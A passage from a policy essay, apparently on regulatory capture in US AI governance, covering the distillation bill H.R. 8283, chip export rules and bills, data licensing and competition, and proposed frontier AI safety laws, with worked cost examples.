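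Representative Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, also makes the economic argument most directly. He says China can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a close copy appears. The developer recovers its investment in five months, so a six-month lead is enough. If the model earns $100 million a month, the developer needs ten months and may decide not to build it. By the cost-recovery test, the case for more protection depends on how long the lead lasts and how much the model earns during it, which Harrigan's figures alone can't settle.

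The public evidence is also incomplete. In July a White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). These statements make it harder to dismiss the complaints as corporate lobbying. But the number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them, and even Just Security, which supports sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how much any Chinese developer depended on distillation.

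Sanctions may also come too late. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If Kimi K3 did learn from Fable, the abilities it gained would remain in the copies people already have, even if Moonshot were punished.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, is among those who see the campaign against distillation as regulatory capture. The text of H.R. 8283 gives this charge some support. The companies asking for protection could widen the definition of an attack by changing their own terms of service. They would also supply much of the evidence. The federal government would then punish breaches of a ban on competition that the same companies have hardly tried to enforce in court.

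Sanctions could also help closed developers against rivals that have copied nothing from them. Just Security acknowledges that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open models. Some of these firms might switch to a closed American model to avoid legal trouble. University researchers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, a normal technique they might avoid if politicians came to treat it as theft.

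Critics also accuse the developers of inconsistency. American developers trained on books and websites without permission and defended this as fair use, but they object when someone else trains on their models' answers. They can reply that these campaigns used false accounts, whereas a person who reads a public website has not lied to get in. This difference is real, but it justifies a narrower rule than the one they would get. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's training on books as lawful while holding it responsible for pirating them. Applied to distillation, the same approach would punish fraudulent access without giving anyone a right over what a model learns. The developers could also point to *Ross*, where the defendant trained a direct competitor and lost, but there Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes.

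Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, reaches a similar conclusion while supporting H.R. 8283. She wants Congress to require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities, so that breaking a company's terms would not be enough. She would also make the government publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it names, and would protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. With these changes, the bill would still serve most of its security purpose because it would apply to the campaigns described in February, but developers could no longer widen it by rewriting their contracts.

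The bill doesn't yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It has a plausible public purpose and would not apply to the developers' American competitors, whom a law written only to protect incumbents would probably cover. Cloud companies face new costs for checking their customers, and industry groups have objected on their behalf. The case for capture would be much stronger if Congress heard Maldonado's objections, kept the clause on terms of service anyway and later extended the rule to American companies.

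### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore sell a restricted model's answers abroad without a licence, but would need one to run the model on servers there. H.R. 8283, by contrast, restricts what foreigners may do with a model's answers. A 2025 American rule that would have controlled exports of weights was withdrawn before it took effect.

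China's draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, which is a form of grandfathering. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But if the ministry used licensing to hold back the best open models, closed American developers would face less competition, whatever Congress did about distillation.

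## Computing power, export quotas and priority access to chips

A company that buys an AI chip owns it much as it would own a lorry, and can resell it, rent it out or borrow against it. None of this required a new statute. The new entitlement is permission to ship or run large numbers of advanced chips abroad. American companies design most of the best chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

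This permission resembles a broadcasting licence more than a copyright. A copyright owner can sue a stranger who copies her work, whereas a chip exporter, like an American radio station after 1927, has only the government's consent, which comes with conditions and can end. The consent is worth most when competitors can't get it. But physics limits how many stations can share a band, while manufacturers can build more chips, so a government that rations chips needs a reason other than crowding. American officials say they want to keep China from using the chips to strengthen its army and overtake American AI developers.

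### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, explain its workings for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless an exemption applied, and the exemptions depended on the buyer's country:

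1. The United States and 18 close allies formed the top tier. Companies based there could put chips in any of these countries without a quota.
2. About 140 other countries, including India, Singapore and Yemen, formed the middle tier, which had quotas.
3. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier, along with Macau, and could buy practically nothing.

A company's nationality was that of its ultimate parent. Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, would have counted as Chinese.

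The quotas limited "total processing performance" instead of the number of chips. A chip's score is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,830. The newer GB300 scores about 60,000, so each one would use up nearly four times as much of a quota.

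| Limit in a middle-tier country | Total processing performance | In H100s | In GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,699 | About 450 |
| Larger orders for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | About 790 million | 49,901 | 13,166 |
| The same, if its government signed a security agreement | About 1.58 billion | 99,802 | About 26,300 |

A single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, which Patel and colleagues put at roughly $1 billion, would have used nearly all of a country's three-year allowance. India had the same allowance as Singapore.

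Large cloud companies had a way to avoid the country caps. A company from a top-tier country could apply to become a "universal validated end user". Chips sent to such a company would not count against any country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

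A cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the 49,901 available for everyone else's large orders there. A company with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. Each company's allowance grew with what it already owned, so the rule had much the same effect as grandfathering. A Malaysian company could apply for a national version of the status, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100s, but it needed a separate approval for each country and had to give the American government a list of its customers.

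### The charge of capture

Patel and colleagues conclude that the rule "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". The three companies already had most of their data centres in the United States, so the percentages would rarely constrain them, although Microsoft's plans for Malaysia came close to the limit. Applicants had to meet 19 requirements and win approval from four government departments, which was easier for a large company than a small one. Oracle, a smaller American cloud company, had planned far more capacity abroad than the limits allowed.

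Oracle objected loudly to the rule, which Glueck (2025), one of its executives, calls "market allocation" in *America Last*. He calculates that a company using its full 7 percent in each middle-tier country would reach its overall limit after three and a half countries. He also points out that the formula ignored what chips were used for. A company could export more chips to Brazil by installing more chips for video games in Ohio, even though this did not make the exports safer. Nvidia, which stood to lose foreign sales, also publicly attacked the rule, arguing that it would hurt American competitiveness without improving security.

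Critics understated the security case. Chinese buyers had been getting restricted chips through countries with no controls, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance could rent them from data centres abroad. In Malaysia alone, Patel and colleagues were tracking about three gigawatts of planned data centres, roughly what Meta had used worldwide a year earlier. A limit on the share of chips in any one country would at least keep the largest clusters where American officials could inspect them. But the exemption for small orders was a weak point, because a smuggler with enough shell companies could buy 1,699 H100s at a time.

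Glueck also objected that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. That depends on whether China could make enough good chips to replace American ones, and he offered little evidence about its chip output. His main example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained on weaker American-designed chips.

There is little evidence that the biggest cloud companies caused the rule. Glueck himself complains that officials consulted nobody in the industry, and suggests that they took the idea from think tanks such as RAND. Gibson Dunn's law firm note *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) attributes the rule to a broad process across government departments. The rule also required approved companies to meet a federal security standard that, on Glueck's reading, no data centre outside American jurisdiction could satisfy, and companies writing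 a rule for themselves would be unlikely to ask for that. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires deliberate and effective action by the industry, and nobody has documented any here.

### The control on weights

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need a licence to send such weights outside the top tier, and Commerce would normally refuse it. The restriction also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on controlled chips, because those chips relied on American technology.

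Open models were exempt, and so were closed models that had taken less computing than the best open one. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that level. The reasoning was that there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download its equal. Customers in India could still have used a controlled model over the internet, but its developer would have needed a licence to put a copy of the weights in a data centre there. China's draft controls of October 2026 make a similar distinction.

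This limited what developers could do with their own models but gave them no claim against anyone who copied the weights, so it was not a property right in weights. It also put closed developers at a disadvantage against open ones. H.R. 8283, the bill against foreign distillation, would instead favor closed developers by protecting only closed models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* reports that the Trump administration announced on 12 May that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

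### American buyers first

Congress then considered giving American customers first refusal on advanced chips. Under the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, a company could export these chips to China or other adversaries only after American buyers had the chance to buy them. The proposal also came to include an exemption letting trusted American companies ship chips to their own data centres abroad with less licensing. The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill.

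To see who would gain, suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter. American buyers want 90,000 at $30,000 each, and Chinese buyers want 30,000 at $36,000 each.

| | Highest bidder first | American buyers first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to American buyers | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Chips sold to Chinese buyers | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $3.18 billion | $3.06 billion |

In this example, first refusal costs Nvidia $120 million, and American buyers get 20,000 more chips without having to match the Chinese price. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy many chips, reportedly supported the bill, and the exemption would also have made it easier for them to build abroad. Anthropic reportedly supported it too. It rents much of its computing power from large cloud companies and competes with Chinese developers, so it stood to gain if chips went to American buyers instead of Chinese ones,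 though its stated reason was national security.

A small American company would have gained less. The right of first refusal would have put it ahead of a Chinese buyer but not Microsoft, and Nvidia would still have decided which American order to fill first.

Nvidia said that it did not make American customers wait to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If so, Nvidia would have lost few sales to the right of first refusal, which only matters when there aren't enough chips for everyone. Nvidia could still reasonably worry about the paperwork, and about American customers who might claim a shortage to delay a rival's delivery.

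The security argument for giving American buyers first refusal also seems odd at first. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, it is just as dangerous when no American wants it, and a ban would be simpler. The bill's supporters could answer that the lead over China matters most. In the example, moving 20,000 chips from Chinese buyers to American ones widens the gap between them by 40,000 chips. That answer is fair, but it is at least as consistent with a bill meant to help American industry as with one meant to keep chips from China's army.

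The White House opposed the bill as well, and in December 2025 congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia's lobbying is much better documented than any by the cloud companies over the Diffusion Rule, but its effect is hard to judge because the president had his own plans for selling chips to China.

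### The licensing terms of January 2026

President Trump announced those plans on 8 December, within days of the bill's defeat. JD Supra reports that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Commerce had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. It would now consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H100 easily meets the first condition, but the GB300's score is nearly three times the limit.

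An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States;
- it will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- total shipments of that product to China will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own users;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

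The promise not to delay American orders closely matches the requirement in the GAIN AI Act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) claims that the administration had adopted the bill's core principles. So the big American buyers got priority after all, at least for these chips, and Nvidia got permission to sell to China.

The cap of one half favours established chip makers. A company that has sold 300,000 of a chip in the United States may send 150,000 to China, but one with no American sales may send none. The policy also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This restriction is reasonable, since Nvidia had previously designed chips for China that stayed just under the limits. But a start-up whose first chip went on sale in February 2026 cannot qualify, even if its chip is weaker than the H200.

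| | Radio licence, 1927 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | H200 policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | Existing stations | Companies from allied countries, above all those with large data centres at home | American buyers |
| What the permission covers | Using a frequency | Sending chips to middle-tier countries | Sending chips up to the H200 to China |
| Length | Up to 3 years, renewable | Country caps ran to 2027 | Until Commerce changes the policy |
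| Price | None | None | A 25 percent fee |
| Main exception | No ownership | Small orders | Newer models do not qualify |
| Who runs it | Federal Radio Commission | Commerce, with three other departments | Commerce, with other agencies |

The fee is the clearest difference from radio, where broadcasters got their licences free and kept their whole value. With chips, the Treasury takes a share of what permission to sell to China is worth. The fee also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the policy in a press release, saying that controlled sales would strengthen America's technology industry.

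The H200 policy does not quite test the prediction that governments will ration compute according to existing holdings, because Commerce judges applications one at a time and lets Nvidia choose its customers rather than dividing a fixed quota among buyers. The Diffusion Rule would have been a better test, but it never operated. Both rules were also hard for outsiders to influence or study. Commerce issued the 2026 policy without asking for public comment, as export control law allows, so there is much less evidence of who asked for what than there would be for a bill in Congress.

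The permission has been worth less than Nvidia hoped. Lawfare reports that China both approved and restricted imports of the same chips. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, but Faisal reports that it had earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the previous quarter.

### Three bills in the defence package

Many members of Congress thought the president had given away too much. On 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 policy took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Forkast. The bill would let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip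 measures to the defence bill for 2027.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The House committee had wanted two years. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of weaker chips would not reduce American supply. This would write into law the priority for American buyers, which is now a policy that any president can change.

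Earlier versions also revived the exemption for trusted companies. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* describes the House bill's conditions on security, ownership, sourcing and audits, and in May the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) promised faster exports to allies for companies that met such standards. Banks left the exemption out of his July list of the main provisions, so it may not have survived. If it has, the large cloud companies would again be the most likely to qualify.

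The Chip Security Act would make exporters track where their chips end up, through inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip itself. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. If Foster's account is right, regulators may have trouble finding out whether a chip rule can work, because the companies that know best are the ones that would have to follow it.

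On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software. The requirement might satisfy Congress at little cost to Nvidia. It would also let Nvidia see more of its customers' data centres. A rival chip maker would have to build its own system.

The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China, and give those countries 150 days to bring their rules into line. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. During negotiations, lawmakers softened the bill's ban on servicing restricted machines there, so ASML would now need American permission to service them.

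Technology companies opposed all three bills to some degree, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the office reposted in July. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two chip makers were asking the White House in September to remove or weaken the provisions. The same approach had worked for Nvidia a year earlier.

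On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the final approval needed for the export-control measures. At a hearing the same day, he questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling (opening statements in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes language aimed at such remote use. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*).

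As of 4 December, Congress had not voted on the final package. If it passes with the three measures intact, legislators will have defeated one of the world's richest companies without pressure from an equally rich industry, since the cloud companies mainly wanted priority and exemptions, not chip tracking or restrictions on Dutch machines. The closest earlier case of such a defeat is the Statute of Anne.

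### Electricity and public computers

A data centre also needs a connection to the power grid, and where the grid is full, a place in the queue works much like a quota. In Ohio, the utility AEP had requests from data centres for about 30 gigawatts, far more than it could supply. In 2025 state regulators let it require large new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell by more than half.

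The terms protect households from paying for power lines that go unused, and they discourage companies from reserving power they may not need. They also favour companies that can promise 12 years of payments, and they do not apply to data centres that were already connected. A start-up would usually have to rent space from a company that already had a connection.

Governments also allocate computing time. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American pilot programme that began in 2024, reviews researchers' proposals and gives them time on public and donated machines. This is closer to the old comparative hearings for radio licences than to a market. The amounts are too small, compared with what a frontier developer uses, to have much effect on who can build the most capable models, but they let university researchers work on questions that no cloud company would fund.

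## What the new rules do to competition among frontier developers

Very few companies can train the most capable AI models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a bill in Congress, counts roughly five developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year.

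Five companies can still compete hard. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Ecosystem Poses IP Risk and Antitrust Considerations* (2024), the law professor Jonathan Barnett saw no reason yet for antitrust action. He pointed out that newcomers such as OpenAI had received money and computing power from larger partners, usually without promising to deal only with them. But those partners often sell competing models, so they can influence how well a newcomer does.

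Barnett attributed the high cost of entry mostly to chips and cloud services. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing GPT-4 and three other large models. Chips and other equipment made up most of the rest. Abolishing copyright would not remove these costs. Even the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books is only 15 percent of the $10 billion that puts a developer among the top five. Rules about data therefore can't explain most of the concentration, but they can matter to a company that has raised little more than it needs for chips and staff.

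### One bill, charged two ways

Suppose a large developer takes in $50 billion a year and a start-up takes in $50 million. Both train on the same library, and the library's owners want $1.5 billion from the large developer. They could charge every developer that sum or 3 percent of a year's revenue. Assume each company keeps 20 percent of its revenue after its other costs.

| | Large developer | Start-up |
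|---|---|---|
| Profit before paying for data | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Lump sum | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Profit after the lump sum | $8.5 billion | Loss of $1.49 billion |
| Royalty of 3 percent | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million |
| Profit after the royalty | $8.5 billion | $8.5 million |

The large developer pays the same either way, but the lump sum bankrupts the start-up. At this margin a company would need revenue of $7.5 billion to break even in the year it paid. Spreading the payment over ten years would not help much, because the start-up would still owe three times its revenue every year.

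The large developer might even prefer paying the lump sum to getting the data for free. The lump sum costs 15 percent of a year's profit but keeps newcomers out, so the developer gains if their competition would have cost it more.

American copyright law already works more like the lump sum, because the legal minimum for damages depends on the number of works, not on what the defendant earns. The minimum for the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost the start-up about seven years' revenue.

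A royalty causes other problems. A start-up owes it even in a year when it loses money. A company that gives its model away has no sales on which to charge it, and Google could argue that the income from AI answers in its search results is advertising income. Someone would have to decide how much of Google's revenue counts, and Google could afford a long dispute.

### Two claims about copyright and monopoly

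People who want more competition in AI disagree about whether developers should have to pay at all for the works they train on. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue that requiring licences would entrench the richest companies. No register shows who owns most works. Reddit's users own their comments, and many old publishing contracts leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher controls AI training. Finding out who holds the rights costs a small developer as much as a large one.

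Some large companies also have their own training material. The terms of service at Meta and Google let them train on what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, each of which has more than a billion users. Google has scanned 40 million books. Carrier and Slater add that big copyright owners may refuse to license their work for a product that threatens their business, and doubt that individual creators would gain much. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when it had trained on more than 2 billion images, so giving the whole company to the owners of those images would have paid them about 50 cents per image.

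The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) calls this reasoning backwards, because data is expensive even when nobody has to pay for permission. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, spent "tens of millions of dollars" on scanning, and kept the resulting collection secret. Copyhype argues that if copyright owners could rely on being paid, other firms would assemble licensed collections and sell them at various prices, and a newcomer could buy one instead of scanning books itself.

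Copyhype also quotes Barnett's argument that if content has no enforceable price, only companies that make their money from something else can afford to produce it. For instance, a search company could pay reporters out of its advertising income, while an independent news agency with nothing else to sell would close. Weak copyright would then leave both content and AI in the hands of a few integrated firms.

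The evidence for Carrier and Slater's claim is more direct, because it concerns costs newcomers face now. A licence fee comes on top of the cost of collecting and cleaning text, so what Anthropic spent on scanning isn't evidence that stronger copyright would make entry cheaper. But Anthropic scanned millions of books when it was about three years old, which weakens Carrier and Slater's point that only the largest technology companies could afford to match Google's scanning.

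Barnett's claim is mostly a forecast. Supporting it would require evidence that independent producers are closing for lack of licence income or selling themselves to AI companies. American database companies flourished without a special right by relying on contracts and passwords, which suggests that producers can sometimes do without one. This is harder for a newspaper, which can't hide its articles from AI developers without also hiding them from many of its readers.

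Both claims matter more for specialised products than for large general models, where chips and staff cost far more than data. Ross, the legal search company, for example, needed something close to one particular collection, and the collection's owner wanted to keep Ross out of the market.

### When a newcomer can't buy

Exclusive licences can leave a newcomer unable to buy data at any price. Suppose a medical publisher could license its archive to three developers for $10 million each. A developer that wants the archive to itself must offer more than $30 million. It will do so if excluding the other two is worth more than $20 million to it, which is much more likely for a company with billions in sales to defend than for a start-up.

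The start-up might still learn some of what is in the archive by training its own model on the answers of a model trained on the archive. Most large developers' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way. The ban protects a developer's investment, but it also makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. It is hardest on a start-up that has been paying to use a frontier model and now wants to build its own, because it still needs its account while it does so.

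Giving American buyers priority for chips, as in the GAIN AI Act, would not help an American start-up much either, because a chip maker with more orders than it can fill has good reason to favor its largest regular customers.

These restrictions are worse together than separately. A company short of data can use extra computing power to generate more training data, and one short of computing power can reduce how much it needs by training on a better model's outputs. A start-up that faces all three restrictions can do neither.

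### Safety law as a barrier

A safety law can also keep out newcomers if complying costs a small developer as much as a large one. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and critics accused the company of trying to keep new competitors out of the market.

Experts interviewed soon afterwards were more worried about the opposite. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 specialists how the industry might capture American AI policy. The specialists mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what politicians discuss, in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. The interviews show what informed people suspected, but not how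 often capture happened.

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised, went furthest to spare small companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the three tiers in the July version.

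| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously |

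The start-up in the earlier example would have no obligations unless it trained a very large model, and would avoid the audit until it had spent $1 billion. A June draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so it would not have covered a heavily funded company with few customers. The July version covers more of these companies, but one that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still avoid the audit.

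Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so small developers can be confident that the law won't gradually expand to cover them. The rule is odd for safety, though, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

The maximum fines depend less on a developer's size. A developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. That is less than 1 percent of a day's revenue for the $50 billion developer. For the start-up, if it trained a model large enough to be covered, it would be about seven days' revenue.

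Established developers could also benefit from the July version's requirement that safety frameworks follow widely accepted practice, since they developed much of that practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI plan, warns that the plan's risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. The companies with the most safety researchers are likely to help invent those methods, which may then suit their own models.

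Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Unlike a radio licence, approval for one model doesn't use up a frequency that another needs. But delay could still hurt small developers more than large ones. A start-up with enough cash for a year would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait, while a large company could keep selling its older models.

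The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strictest proposal. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast models improve or how fast developers increase the resources they use.

The form of such a limit affects whether followers can catch up. Suppose the leading developer trains with 100 units of computing power and a follower with 50. If each is allowed to double its use once a year and does so, they will reach 400 and 200 after two years, and the follower can't close the gap. If both face a ceiling of 200 instead, the follower can catch up as soon as it can pay for the chips. A limit on growth would be a kind of grandfathering, although the draft doesn't require the regulator to choose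 that form.

### Anthropic's draft and the charge of capture

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent threat of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

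Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. The investor David Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill for covering too many companies. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

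An incumbent could gain from weak duties, which save it money, and from a low threshold, which extends those duties to its smaller rivals. But weaker duties also do less to keep competitors out, so the two gains work against each other.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wants passed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The company promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

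Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires that the industry acted deliberately and that its action worked. A bill written by a frontier developer is unusually good evidence of deliberate action, but so far the action hasn't worked. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

Much of the pressure for strict rules comes from people who don't sell models. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in urging Senate leaders to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. Large developers might still benefit from those standards, much as large drug companies can benefit from safety rules that others wanted. That is a good reason to keep paperwork light for small developers, but not to exempt them altogether,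 because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company trains it.

### Chinese open models

The most direct competition for the leading closed developers comes from China. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it and run it on rented chips, which saves a start-up most of the cost of training. Closed developers can then charge only about as much extra as their better quality is worth to customers. The open models make it much easier to start a company that uses AI, but they don't create another frontier developer. This competition depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away and on Beijing continuing to let them.

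On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of these models a security risk. According to The Record, their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models.

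A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China. But it can't easily rule out that someone trained the model to behave badly in rare situations, so a power station or a military contractor has reason to worry. The proposed ban would leave most private customers free to choose, but it could still affect them, because a software firm that sells to both the government and private buyers may not want to maintain two versions of its product. Closed American developers would pick up some of those customers whether or not they had asked for the ban. American open models could replace the lost competition, but only if someone pays to train them.

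The FRONTIER Act might also affect companies that adapt open models. The July text includes both the original training and later changes in a model's total operations. A start-up that made small changes to a very large Chinese model could therefore count as a frontier developer if a court decided that the changes amounted to training the model. Congress could prevent this by counting only the operations the start-up itself performed.

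### Remedies and their record

Royalties that rise with sales have a fairly good record. The American music licence of 1909 let small makers of piano rolls compete with Aeolian, though a percentage of receipts would have held its value better than the fixed fee of two cents per roll. RCA charged a percentage for its radio patents, but its minimum payment cancelled the benefit for small firms. A royalty on training data should therefore have a fixed date for reviewing the rate and no minimum payment.

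Expiry dates work only if the holder can't count on renewal. The London booksellers' rights in old books expired in 1731, and the booksellers fought for another 43 years to keep them but lost. American radio stations' licences also expired, but were usually renewed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to the booksellers' rights, because even a final order lapses after 90 days and the government needs a new finding to renew it. Legislators could similarly limit exclusive data licences to a year or two, but they would also have to make companies disclose those licences.

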